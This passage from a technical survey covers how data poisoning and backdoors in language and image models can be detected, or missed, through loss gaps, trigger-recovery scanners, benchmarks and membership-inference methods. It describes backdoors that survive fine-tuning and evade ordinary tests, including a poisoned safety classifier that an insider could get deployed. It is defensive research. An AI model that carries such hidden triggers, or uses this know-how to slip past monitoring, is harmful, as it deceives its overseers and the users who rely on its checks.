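The real difference is probably smaller than 10 nats per token. If the models had used the same vocabulary as the gibberish, the poisoned documents would have averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens. The models' own vocabulary apparently split each random token into two or three pieces, which would spread its 12 nats over those pieces, at roughly 5 nats per training token. The measured perplexities fit this estimate, since a perplexity of 200 corresponds to a loss of 5.3 nats. On these figures, the poison raises the average training loss by about 0.000005 nats.

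The losses of single documents would be more useful. A document with a loss of 5 nats per token stands out from normal prose, although corrupted files and tables of random-looking numbers, both common on the web, would probably stand out too. Other kinds of poison would be harder to detect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The poisoned passages were machine-translated German, so their loss was probably close to that of other German text, except where the language changed.

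### Ordinary tests of poisoned models

A backdoor that barely changes the average training loss could still damage the model in ways that held-out tests would detect. Souly and colleagues checked for such damage by testing one of their German-switching models on eight standard language benchmarks. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's on all eight.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data, performed as well as clean models after pretraining and after each later stage of training. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples.

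Even a test that includes the trigger can underestimate a backdoor if it is run before fine-tuning. In one test of the 4-billion-parameter models, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time after pretraining but 16.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions from example answers. By contrast, Souly and colleagues had found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive such later training. A developer therefore cannot assume that a backdoor will fade or stay as weak as it first appears.

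Fine-tuned models can hide a backdoor just as well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it almost always agrees with the wrong suggestion when the question begins with a secret phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

### Early evidence that models learn poison slowly

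Because average losses reveal so little, a defender has to examine individual examples and know whether poisoned ones have higher or lower losses than clean ones. In image models, this depended on the trigger, though networks usually learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The first experiments on text suggested that language models learn them more slowly.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to 67,439 clean ones to make the model give a positive label to any review that mentioned a certain James Bond film. When all 50 examples contained the film's title, the attack worked every time. Across all their attacks on this task, validation accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.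 The attack success rate rose gradually during training, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then levelled off.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, plus 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels. The attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Stopping at two epochs lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Both papers suggest early stopping as a partial defence, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success and so cannot tell when to stop.

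The attack success rate is measured on new inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss on the poisoned training examples. Wan and colleagues also ranked all the training examples by their loss after two epochs and removed those with the highest. To eliminate half of the poison, they had to remove 6.3% of the data, or about 315 examples, of which 50 were poisoned. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack success rate to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%.

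The same filter's effectiveness depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Eliminating half of the poison required removing 22.4% of the data when the loss came from the model before fine-tuning, but 53.2% when it came from the model at the sixth epoch. Removing a random half of the data would also eliminate about half of the poison, so by the sixth epoch the loss ranking was no better than chance.

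### Later evidence that models learn poison quickly

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, found that poisoned examples tended to have unusually low losses. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller language model, on four text datasets, usually with 20% of the examples poisoned. For each example i, they averaged the following score over E epochs:

μ_i = (1/E) × sum over epochs e of 1 / (1 − p_(e,i))

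Here p_(e,i) is the probability that the model gave the example's label at epoch e. The score is 100 when p is 0.99 and 1,000 when p is 0.999, although the loss falls only from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. The score therefore separates examples that the model fits very well from those that it fits almost perfectly. Most poisoned examples had high scores.

Removing the examples with the highest scores reduced the attack success rate on film reviews to 4.1% for a simple attack that used a fixed sentence as its trigger. The success rate was still 95.6% when the attack instead replaced words with synonyms. He and colleagues suggest that models need longer to associate this subtler trigger with its label.

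SEEP, the full method, uses the score only to find a starting group, the 1% of examples with the highest scores. It then adds examples whose internal representations in the model are close to those already selected, and stops when the new ones no longer resemble the starting group. SEEP lowered the success rate of the synonym attack on film reviews to 29.4%. The share of clean examples it wrongly flagged ranged from 0.03% in two tests to 22.95% in a test on news articles.

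He et al. also tried Anti-Backdoor Learning on text. Against the synonym attack on a question-answering dataset, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2% when 5% of the data was poisoned, but left it at 93.9% when 1% was poisoned. They attribute this failure to the method's first step, which isolated the wrong examples.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested Wan and colleagues' high-loss filter on poison that models learn quickly. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the fine-tuning data for three tasks. After two epochs, they ranked the examples by the loss on each example's output, treating high loss as suspicious. They scored the filter by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. The table also gives their results for a filter that uses the perplexity of each input under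 GPT-2, an older language model.

| Task | AUROC, high output loss | AUROC, high input perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.414 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.000 | 0.084 |

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, while a score near zero means the loss separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Poisoned outputs had lower losses than nearly all the clean ones, so a filter that removed high-loss examples would have kept the poison and deleted clean data. Reversing the ranking changes each AUROC to one minus its value, which gives 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000 for output loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

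Reversing the scores still does not produce a working detector. The first task had 5% poison, so 1,000 training examples would include 50 poisoned and 950 clean ones. At an AUROC of 0.971, about 28 of the clean examples would have a lower loss than a typical poisoned one. A defender would also have to decide in advance whether high or low scores indicate poison. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

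The perplexity results show a similar reversal. Wallace and colleagues ranked reviews by perplexity because some of their poisoned examples were not fluent English. After inspecting 622 of 6,970 examples, they had found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, because many genuine reviews were also hard to predict. In two of Wu and colleagues' tasks, where the trigger was a topic that already occurred in the data, the poisoned inputs had low perplexity. This may be due to their subject and style, and a filter for low perplexity would also remove clean text of the same kind.

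### Why the direction varies

The text experiments differ in several ways that could affect how quickly a model learns the poison.

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | 0.07% | The attack took hold more slowly than the main task |
| Wan and colleagues | About 2% | Poisoned examples tended to have high losses after two epochs, but not after six |
| He and colleagues | Mostly 20% | The model fitted most poisoned examples very closely, with exceptions for a subtle trigger |
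| Wu and colleagues | 2% to 10% | Poisoned examples had lower losses than nearly all clean ones after two epochs |

Wan et al. and Wu et al. got opposite results at poisoning rates of about 2%, so the rate cannot be the whole explanation. The number of poisoned examples may matter more, as it did in Souly et al.'s experiments. With 100 poisoned examples and two epochs, a model has only 200 chances to learn from them. It would have many more with a larger dataset at the same poisoning rate.

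The choice of examples probably matters too. Wan and colleagues picked examples that another model would get badly wrong, so their losses started high. In Wu and colleagues' data, every poisoned example for a given task had the same kind of answer, such as a fixed label, which is easy to learn.

Clean data can also affect whether the model learns the backdoor at all. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a few poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor when they are the only fine-tuning data, but succeed reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They explain this with a toy model in which the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature should trigger the bad behaviour, and the clean examples resolve the ambiguity by showing normal behaviour without the trigger. Diluting the poison reduces its share of the average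 loss but may strengthen the attack. A defender who tests suspicious examples by training a model on them alone could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

### Recovering poison from a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no access to its training data and cannot compute its training loss at all. But a model that has memorised poisoned text has a very low loss on it and may reproduce it when prompted. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on this. It works in four steps:

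1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, since leaked poisoned examples often contain the trigger.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual one, and the model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt.
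4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates causes a large change in behaviour.

The scanner needs no training data and no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, although its last step needs a measure suited to the type of behaviour. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger and five of six that write insecure code after it. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is 21%. In the misses they examined, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low.

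Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the triggers were fixed phrases, which made memorisation more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, and it is unclear whether a model would leak 250 documents out of a collection of 260 billion tokens. The scanner might also miss the gibberish backdoor because it favours triggers that make the output more predictable, and that backdoor makes the output less predictable.

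Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested other ways to recover triggers from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model and knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients found general-purpose phrases that caused the same bad behaviour, but never found the planted trigger.

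A simpler method was to test about 24,000 candidate strings and rank them by how often they caused the behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had included the true trigger among the candidates. A real defender could test every individual token in a vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token phrases.

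These models largely kept their performance on ordinary tasks. However, some scored much higher or lower than expected on tests of truthfulness, and some became easy to manipulate with many different prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider such general weakness a useful warning even when nobody can find the trigger. They conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

### Testing inputs that resemble the trigger

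Inputs similar to the trigger may also activate a backdoor, which gives a defender more ways to find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough. In the smallest models they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Souly and colleagues tested their German-switching models on phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after poisoning, the models sometimes switched language on these phrases, but they behaved normally on inputs with neither the trigger nor a similar phrase. Further training on clean text soon removed this side effect, while the backdoor faded slowly. A developer who tests only the final model could therefore miss a sign of poisoning that was visible earlier.

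*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary safety tests would expose a backdoor in a classifier that flags dangerous requests. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, considers an insider who can alter the training data. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter classifier, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. In the larger set, the poisoned examples are about 0.1% of the data, so if the loss on clean examples were 0.1 nats, they could widen the gap between training and held-out loss by at most 0.0001 nats.

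The held-out tests consisted of harmful requests that the classifier should flag. Backdoored classifiers did not do clearly worse than clean ones on the plain versions of these requests. When Bowers and colleagues placed the same requests inside text designed to persuade the classifier not to flag them, the backdoored classifiers missed more than the clean ones. The size of this effect depended on what else was in the training data, and in some cases it disappeared.

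They repeated the experiment with one of Anthropic's internal classifiers and found at most a small loss of robustness, although they trained only one model for each amount of poison. They concluded that a developer might well have deployed the poisoned classifiers. Human testers who adapt their attacks might find problems that these fixed test sets missed. But the trigger in this study resembled the manipulative text in the tests, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger's form would have no particular reason to choose tests that resemble it.

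## Gaps in ordinary datasets that nobody attacked

Clean datasets can produce gaps between training and held-out loss as wide as those in poisoned datasets, and a developer who sees a wide gap usually has no independent evidence of an attack. Causes of gaps in clean data include memorisation, distribution shift, accidental artefacts, and differences in how the developer measured the two losses. Some of these can also hide a gap that should be visible.

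### Memorisation of random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result. The networks fitted almost all of the random labels, even though the labels had no relationship to the images. The table compares these networks with ones trained on the true labels under similar settings.

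| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes.

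A network that memorises random labels and gets 90% of test images wrong has a training loss close to zero and a held-out loss of at least 0.62 nats. Training on unlearnable examples produces the same pattern. The loss on a held-out set from the same source as the training data distinguishes the two cases, because it is high after memorisation but low after training on unlearnable examples.

The rows with true labels are closer to what a developer would see in practice. All three networks fitted the same clean images perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from 52% to 86%. The choice of network therefore changed the gap far more than the white square, which lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

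Networks take longer to fit noise than real patterns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomly labelled between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* concludes that networks mostly learn patterns early in training and memorise later.

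The point in training at which a gap opens can hint at its cause. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that training loss on unlearnable data usually drops early, so a gap that opens in the first few epochs suggests an easy shortcut, while one that opens late suggests memorisation. The timing does not show whether anyone planted the shortcut. It also cannot distinguish an attacker who flips labels at random from a careless annotator who makes the same mistakes, because the resulting data is identical.

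### Text that a model reads many times

Language models also memorise text that developers reuse, and reuse is becoming more common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good new text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on fixed samples of 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest validation loss in fewer epochs.

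Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, saw the same pattern in a 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens of text. Its validation loss reached its lowest value, 4.015 nats, at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the 100-epoch run and ended well above its level after the first epoch.

The rise in validation loss can be very large. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 134 million parameters was trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss rose from a low of 4.97 nats around epoch 5 to 7.80 nats at epoch 32. This increase of 2.83 nats comes from a single run, but it is larger than the 2.29 nats expected from a ten-class image classifier that has learned only a planted artefact.

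Repeating the training data a few times may do no harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), the validation curves fell throughout training when the model saw its data four times, but some began to rise when it saw the data 128 times. The number of epochs is therefore one of the first things to check when a language model has a wide gap.

Repeating only part of the training data can also raise test loss. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models trained on data that was 10% repeats. Test loss was highest at a particular number of repetitions, around the point where the models began to memorise the repeated text.

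The formula for the poison term applies to any part of a dataset, including accidental duplicates. If duplicates make up 10% of the training tokens and have a loss near zero, while the rest have a loss of 3 nats, the duplicates widen the gap by about 0.3 nats. Each duplicate would also have an unusually low loss, like poison that a model learns quickly.

Training several models may help to distinguish a gap caused by memorisation from one caused by an artefact. Yang, Miao and Bordelon found that averaging the outputs of independently trained models reduced the late rise in validation loss. In their theory, averaging reduces the part of the error that varies between models, but not the part common to all models trained on the same data. Every model would probably learn a strong artefact, so averaging should do little to close the gap it causes. Yang and colleagues did not test this on poisoned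 data.

### Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much distribution shift remains in a trusted held-out set when researchers try hard to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that produced the originals.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, matched the keywords behind each class, and had two team members label the images using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original website, and hired crowd workers to check them. Every model they tested did worse on the new images than on the original test images.

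| Test | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let S and S′ be the original and new test sets, and let D and D′ be the populations they came from:

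L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last part of the gap is sampling error. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way, so chance cannot explain drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

The term L_S − L_D measures overfitting to the original test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If overfitting were the main cause of the gap, newer models should have gained less accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set.

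The remaining term is L_D − L_D′, the difference in loss between the two populations. The new images were apparently slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

Later work traced much of the ImageNet drop to how researchers tried to match the two sets. They used selection frequency, which is how often human annotators agree that an image shows its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this procedure introduced a statistical bias. After they remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 percentage points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mention another possible cause, a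 difference between the two sets in how many images fit more than one label.

The size of the drop matters more than its cause to someone looking for poison. ResNet-110's accuracy fell 8.3 points on the new CIFAR-10 images, more than 15 times the drop from the white square and several times the drop from unlearnable noise on 40% of the training images. Even a carefully built trusted set can therefore produce a mismatch much larger than the effect of many real attacks.

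Across CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the new test set is roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the original test set minus 72.7 percentage points, which predicts 85.3% for ResNet-110. A developer with several models trained on clean data could fit a similar line and check whether a model trained on suspect data falls well below it. The best CIFAR-10 model was almost two points off the line, so this check could reveal widespread poisoning but not a typical backdoor.

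### Hospital markers in X-rays

Some clean datasets contain artefacts that affect a model just as planted ones do. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an external test.

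A network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The network could predict the pneumonia labels well by recognising the hospital. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

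About 10.3% of the X-rays from the two hospitals together show pneumonia, so a model that predicts this rate for every X-ray has a cross-entropy of 0.33 nats. A model that instead predicts each hospital's own rate, 34.2% or 1.2%, has a cross-entropy of 0.22 nats. Using the artefact therefore lowers the loss by 0.11 nats, both on the training data and on a random split from the same hospitals.

In Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%, the rule can be harmful. If the model misidentified Indiana's X-rays as Mount Sinai's, it would predict 34.2% and have a loss of 0.43 nats, compared with 0.06 nats if it predicted the local rate. Training loss and same-source held-out loss would be low and trusted held-out loss high, as they would be if an attacker had added the metal tokens to the images of sick patients.

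Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
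| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, knowing which hospital a patient came from didn't help the network predict pneumonia, and the gap almost disappeared. The more the rates differed, the better the network did on new patients from the training hospitals, while its results in Indiana were lower. The Indiana results are imprecise because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern within the training hospitals is clear.

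A developer could have found this artefact without any external data. When Zech and colleagues tested each hospital group separately, the network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test set to 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients. Within one hospital, every patient has the same hospital marker, so the network can't use it to rank them. The same check works for any suspected artefact whose source is recorded in the dataset, such as a camera, a website or a contributor.

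Splitting by hospital may still not be enough. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images.

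Similar problems appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2021) points out that many studies took their X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of images of children aged one to five. A network could then tell the two groups apart by recognising a child's chest.

Even data from a single institution can shift. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped but ended 11 months apart. The classifier's AUC was 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other.

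### Loss gaps as evidence of membership

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to predict that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Researchers in this field have learned that it is easy to mistake a difference between two datasets for an effect of training.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers often guess which texts a model has seen. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen and pages from 2023 or later as unseen. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier using only the words in each text, without the language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the seen texts, compared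 with 43.2% for the best published membership inference attack. Using only the dates mentioned in each text was enough to identify 52.3%.

Das and colleagues call such methods blind baselines. Theirs beat the best published result on all eight datasets they tested, including some whose creators had tried to remove the differences. One dataset compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a file name linked to a conference deadline.

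In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion on six datasets that more than ten papers had used. A classifier based only on words often did better than the attacks those papers proposed.

When researchers remove other differences between seen and unseen text, most of the apparent success disappears. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used copies of models saved partway through a single pass over shuffled text. The models had been trained only on the text before that point, and because of the shuffling, the text after it came from the same population. The blind baselines had AUCs of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The loss did hardly better, with AUCs of 0.506 to 0.513 for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts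 by date, quality and wording. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version to measure how much the mismatch inflates the results.

A poor choice of comparison text can create a gap much larger than the real effect of training. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used a public index to count exactly how often sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of several models. It created unseen sentences by replacing one word of a real sentence with a near-synonym. The models' loss was about 0.4 nats per token lower on the originals, and this gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or 100 times. The gap apparently came mostly from the novelist's better choice of word rather than from memorization.

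Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the real effect in a randomised experiment. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They then repeated the last stage of its training, which covers 50 billion tokens. The public version had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so they could use it for comparison.

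Training on a new document once lowered the loss on it by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner. Nik Khah's one-word edits made a difference about 18 times as large. The figures come from different kinds of text, but they show how easily a small mismatch can hide the effect of a single exposure or be mistaken for it.

In the experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted had a loss 0.0421 nats lower under the new model than under the released one, probably because the new model had trained on additional papers of the same kind. This spillover was nearly twice the 0.0232-nat effect of inserting a particular paper. Anyone who compared the two models on one paper could therefore mistake a general improvement on scientific writing for evidence that the new model had seen that paper.

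A loss gap can still help show whether a model trained on a collection of documents, if the comparison is good. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting such training at a 5% false positive rate. Using the same evidence to test single documents detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each test on a model that never saw the data in question. If that model also has different losses on the two datasets, the difference must come from the data. A developer checking for poisoned data could use the same control by taking a model trained on other, clean data and comparing its loss on the suspect training set with its loss on the trusted held-out set. If the trusted set is simply harder, this model should have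 a gap too.

### Gaps that come from measurement

The training loss that software reports is often not comparable with the held-out loss. One common reason is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step to reduce overfitting. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, dropout is inactive during evaluation, so the held-out loss comes from the whole network while the reported training loss comes from only part of it. Dropout can also reduce the real gap between the two losses, since Arpit and colleagues found it the most effective of several methods at slowing the memorisation of random labels.

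Data augmentation has a similar effect because it makes the model's task harder in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends random flips for training images but not for test images, and Chen and colleagues replaced random tokens with wrong ones during training but not during evaluation.

A gap can also arise because the two losses are measured at different times. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, a question on a statistics forum, the user mgilson (2017) described a model whose reported training loss was very different from its loss when re-evaluated on the same data. According to the documentation of Keras, a software library, quoted in the answer, the reported figure is an average over the epoch, during which the model keeps improving. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same explanation for a validation loss below the training loss. For example,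 if the loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.0 during an epoch, the reported training loss is 1.5. A held-out loss of 1.1 at the end then gives a gap of −0.4, although the gap for the finished model is +0.1.

Label smoothing can reverse the sign of the gap even when the developer measures both losses at the same moment. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced this method to stop networks from becoming too confident. It replaces the label with a random class with probability ε. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target becomes a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The lowest possible training loss is then

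−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.500 nats

Suppose a network trained on clean images reaches this minimum. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 on 95% of held-out images and 0.01 on the other 5%. The developer measures held-out loss with ordinary labels, as is usual.

| Measurement | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Training loss, smoothed labels | 0.500 |
| Held-out loss, ordinary labels | 0.320 |
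| Reported gap | −0.180 |
| Training loss, ordinary labels | 0.094 |
| Gap with ordinary labels throughout | +0.226 |

The reported gap has the wrong sign. In this example, the network could misclassify up to 9% of held-out images before the reported gap rose above zero.

Dropout, augmentation, averaging over an epoch and label smoothing tend to raise the reported training loss, so they are more likely to hide a gap than to create one. Batch normalisation can create one because it rescales the signals inside a network using the current batch's statistics during training, but stored running averages during evaluation. If the stored averages are poor, the evaluation results can be badly wrong even though the model is fine.

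*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes such a failure in a model that predicts how a simple simulated scene will change. In three of four training runs, validation loss swung by more than its own average and showed no trend. Switching modes on the same saved model changed the loss by 1.15 in one case and 4.59 in another. Recomputing the stored averages using 100 to 200 training batches brought the two modes back into agreement.

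A gap can also appear when the training and held-out sets contain different mixtures of examples. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 nats on common classes and 1.0 on rare ones in both sets. If rare classes make up 10% of the training set and 50% of the held-out set, the average losses are 0.19 and 0.55, a gap of 0.36 nats.

Text length has a similar effect because the model has little context for the first tokens of a document, which makes them harder to predict. If the loss averages 4.0 nats on the first 100 tokens and 2.5 nats afterwards, documents of 1,000 tokens average 2.65 nats and documents of 200 tokens average 3.25.

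A developer can rule out most of these causes with little compute by recalculating both losses with the same saved model, in evaluation mode, with ordinary labels and no augmentation. Comparing the losses class by class, or at the same positions in documents of similar length, controls for differences in the data mixture. Scoring some training data in both training and evaluation modes will show whether batch normalisation is causing the strange result.

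### Leaks that hide a gap

The gap can also be misleadingly small if some held-out examples appear in the training data, because the model may have memorised them, which would lower the held-out loss. If a share q of the held-out examples are copies of training examples and have the same average loss as the rest of the training set, the measured gap is 1 − q times the true gap. With 30% copies, a true gap of 0.30 nats would be measured as 0.21 nats.

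It is hard to keep near-copies of training examples out of held-out data. Zech and colleagues had 112,120 NIH X-rays from only 30,805 patients, so a random split by image would have put many patients in both sets. They split by patient instead. Web text contains many quotations and reprints, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the resulting overlap is one reason seen and unseen text are so hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues note that the training and validation sets of the Pile, a large public text collection, overlap substantially.

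Removing copies does not help when the training and held-out sets share an artefact. The network's AUC of 0.931 on new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH was measured correctly, but it did not show how much the network relied on identifying the hospital.

Removing duplicates can cause a distribution shift if the developer does it within only one of the two sets. Suppose the developer removes duplicates within the training set but checks the held-out set only against the training data. Two near-identical documents that both land in the held-out set will then both stay, so that set will contain more repeated material than the training set. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a classifier based only on words separated two such sets with an AUC of up to 0.86. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

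## Experiments that plant, move or remove a suspected artefact

A planted artefact, an accidental one and a distribution shift can all produce the same two loss curves, so a developer has to run experiments to tell them apart. If an artefact causes the gap, adding it to clean test inputs should change the model's predictions, and a model trained without it should have a much smaller gap. Zech and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment by making the pneumonia rate equal in both hospitals' data, and the gap almost disappeared.

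### Moving the artefact to test images

In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which every class has its own slight blur. They trained ResNet-18 on it, then tested it on clean test images to which they had added the blur of the image's own class, the next class or a random class. A network that had learned only the blurs should score 100%, 0% and 10% respectively. They repeated the test with three other artefacts.

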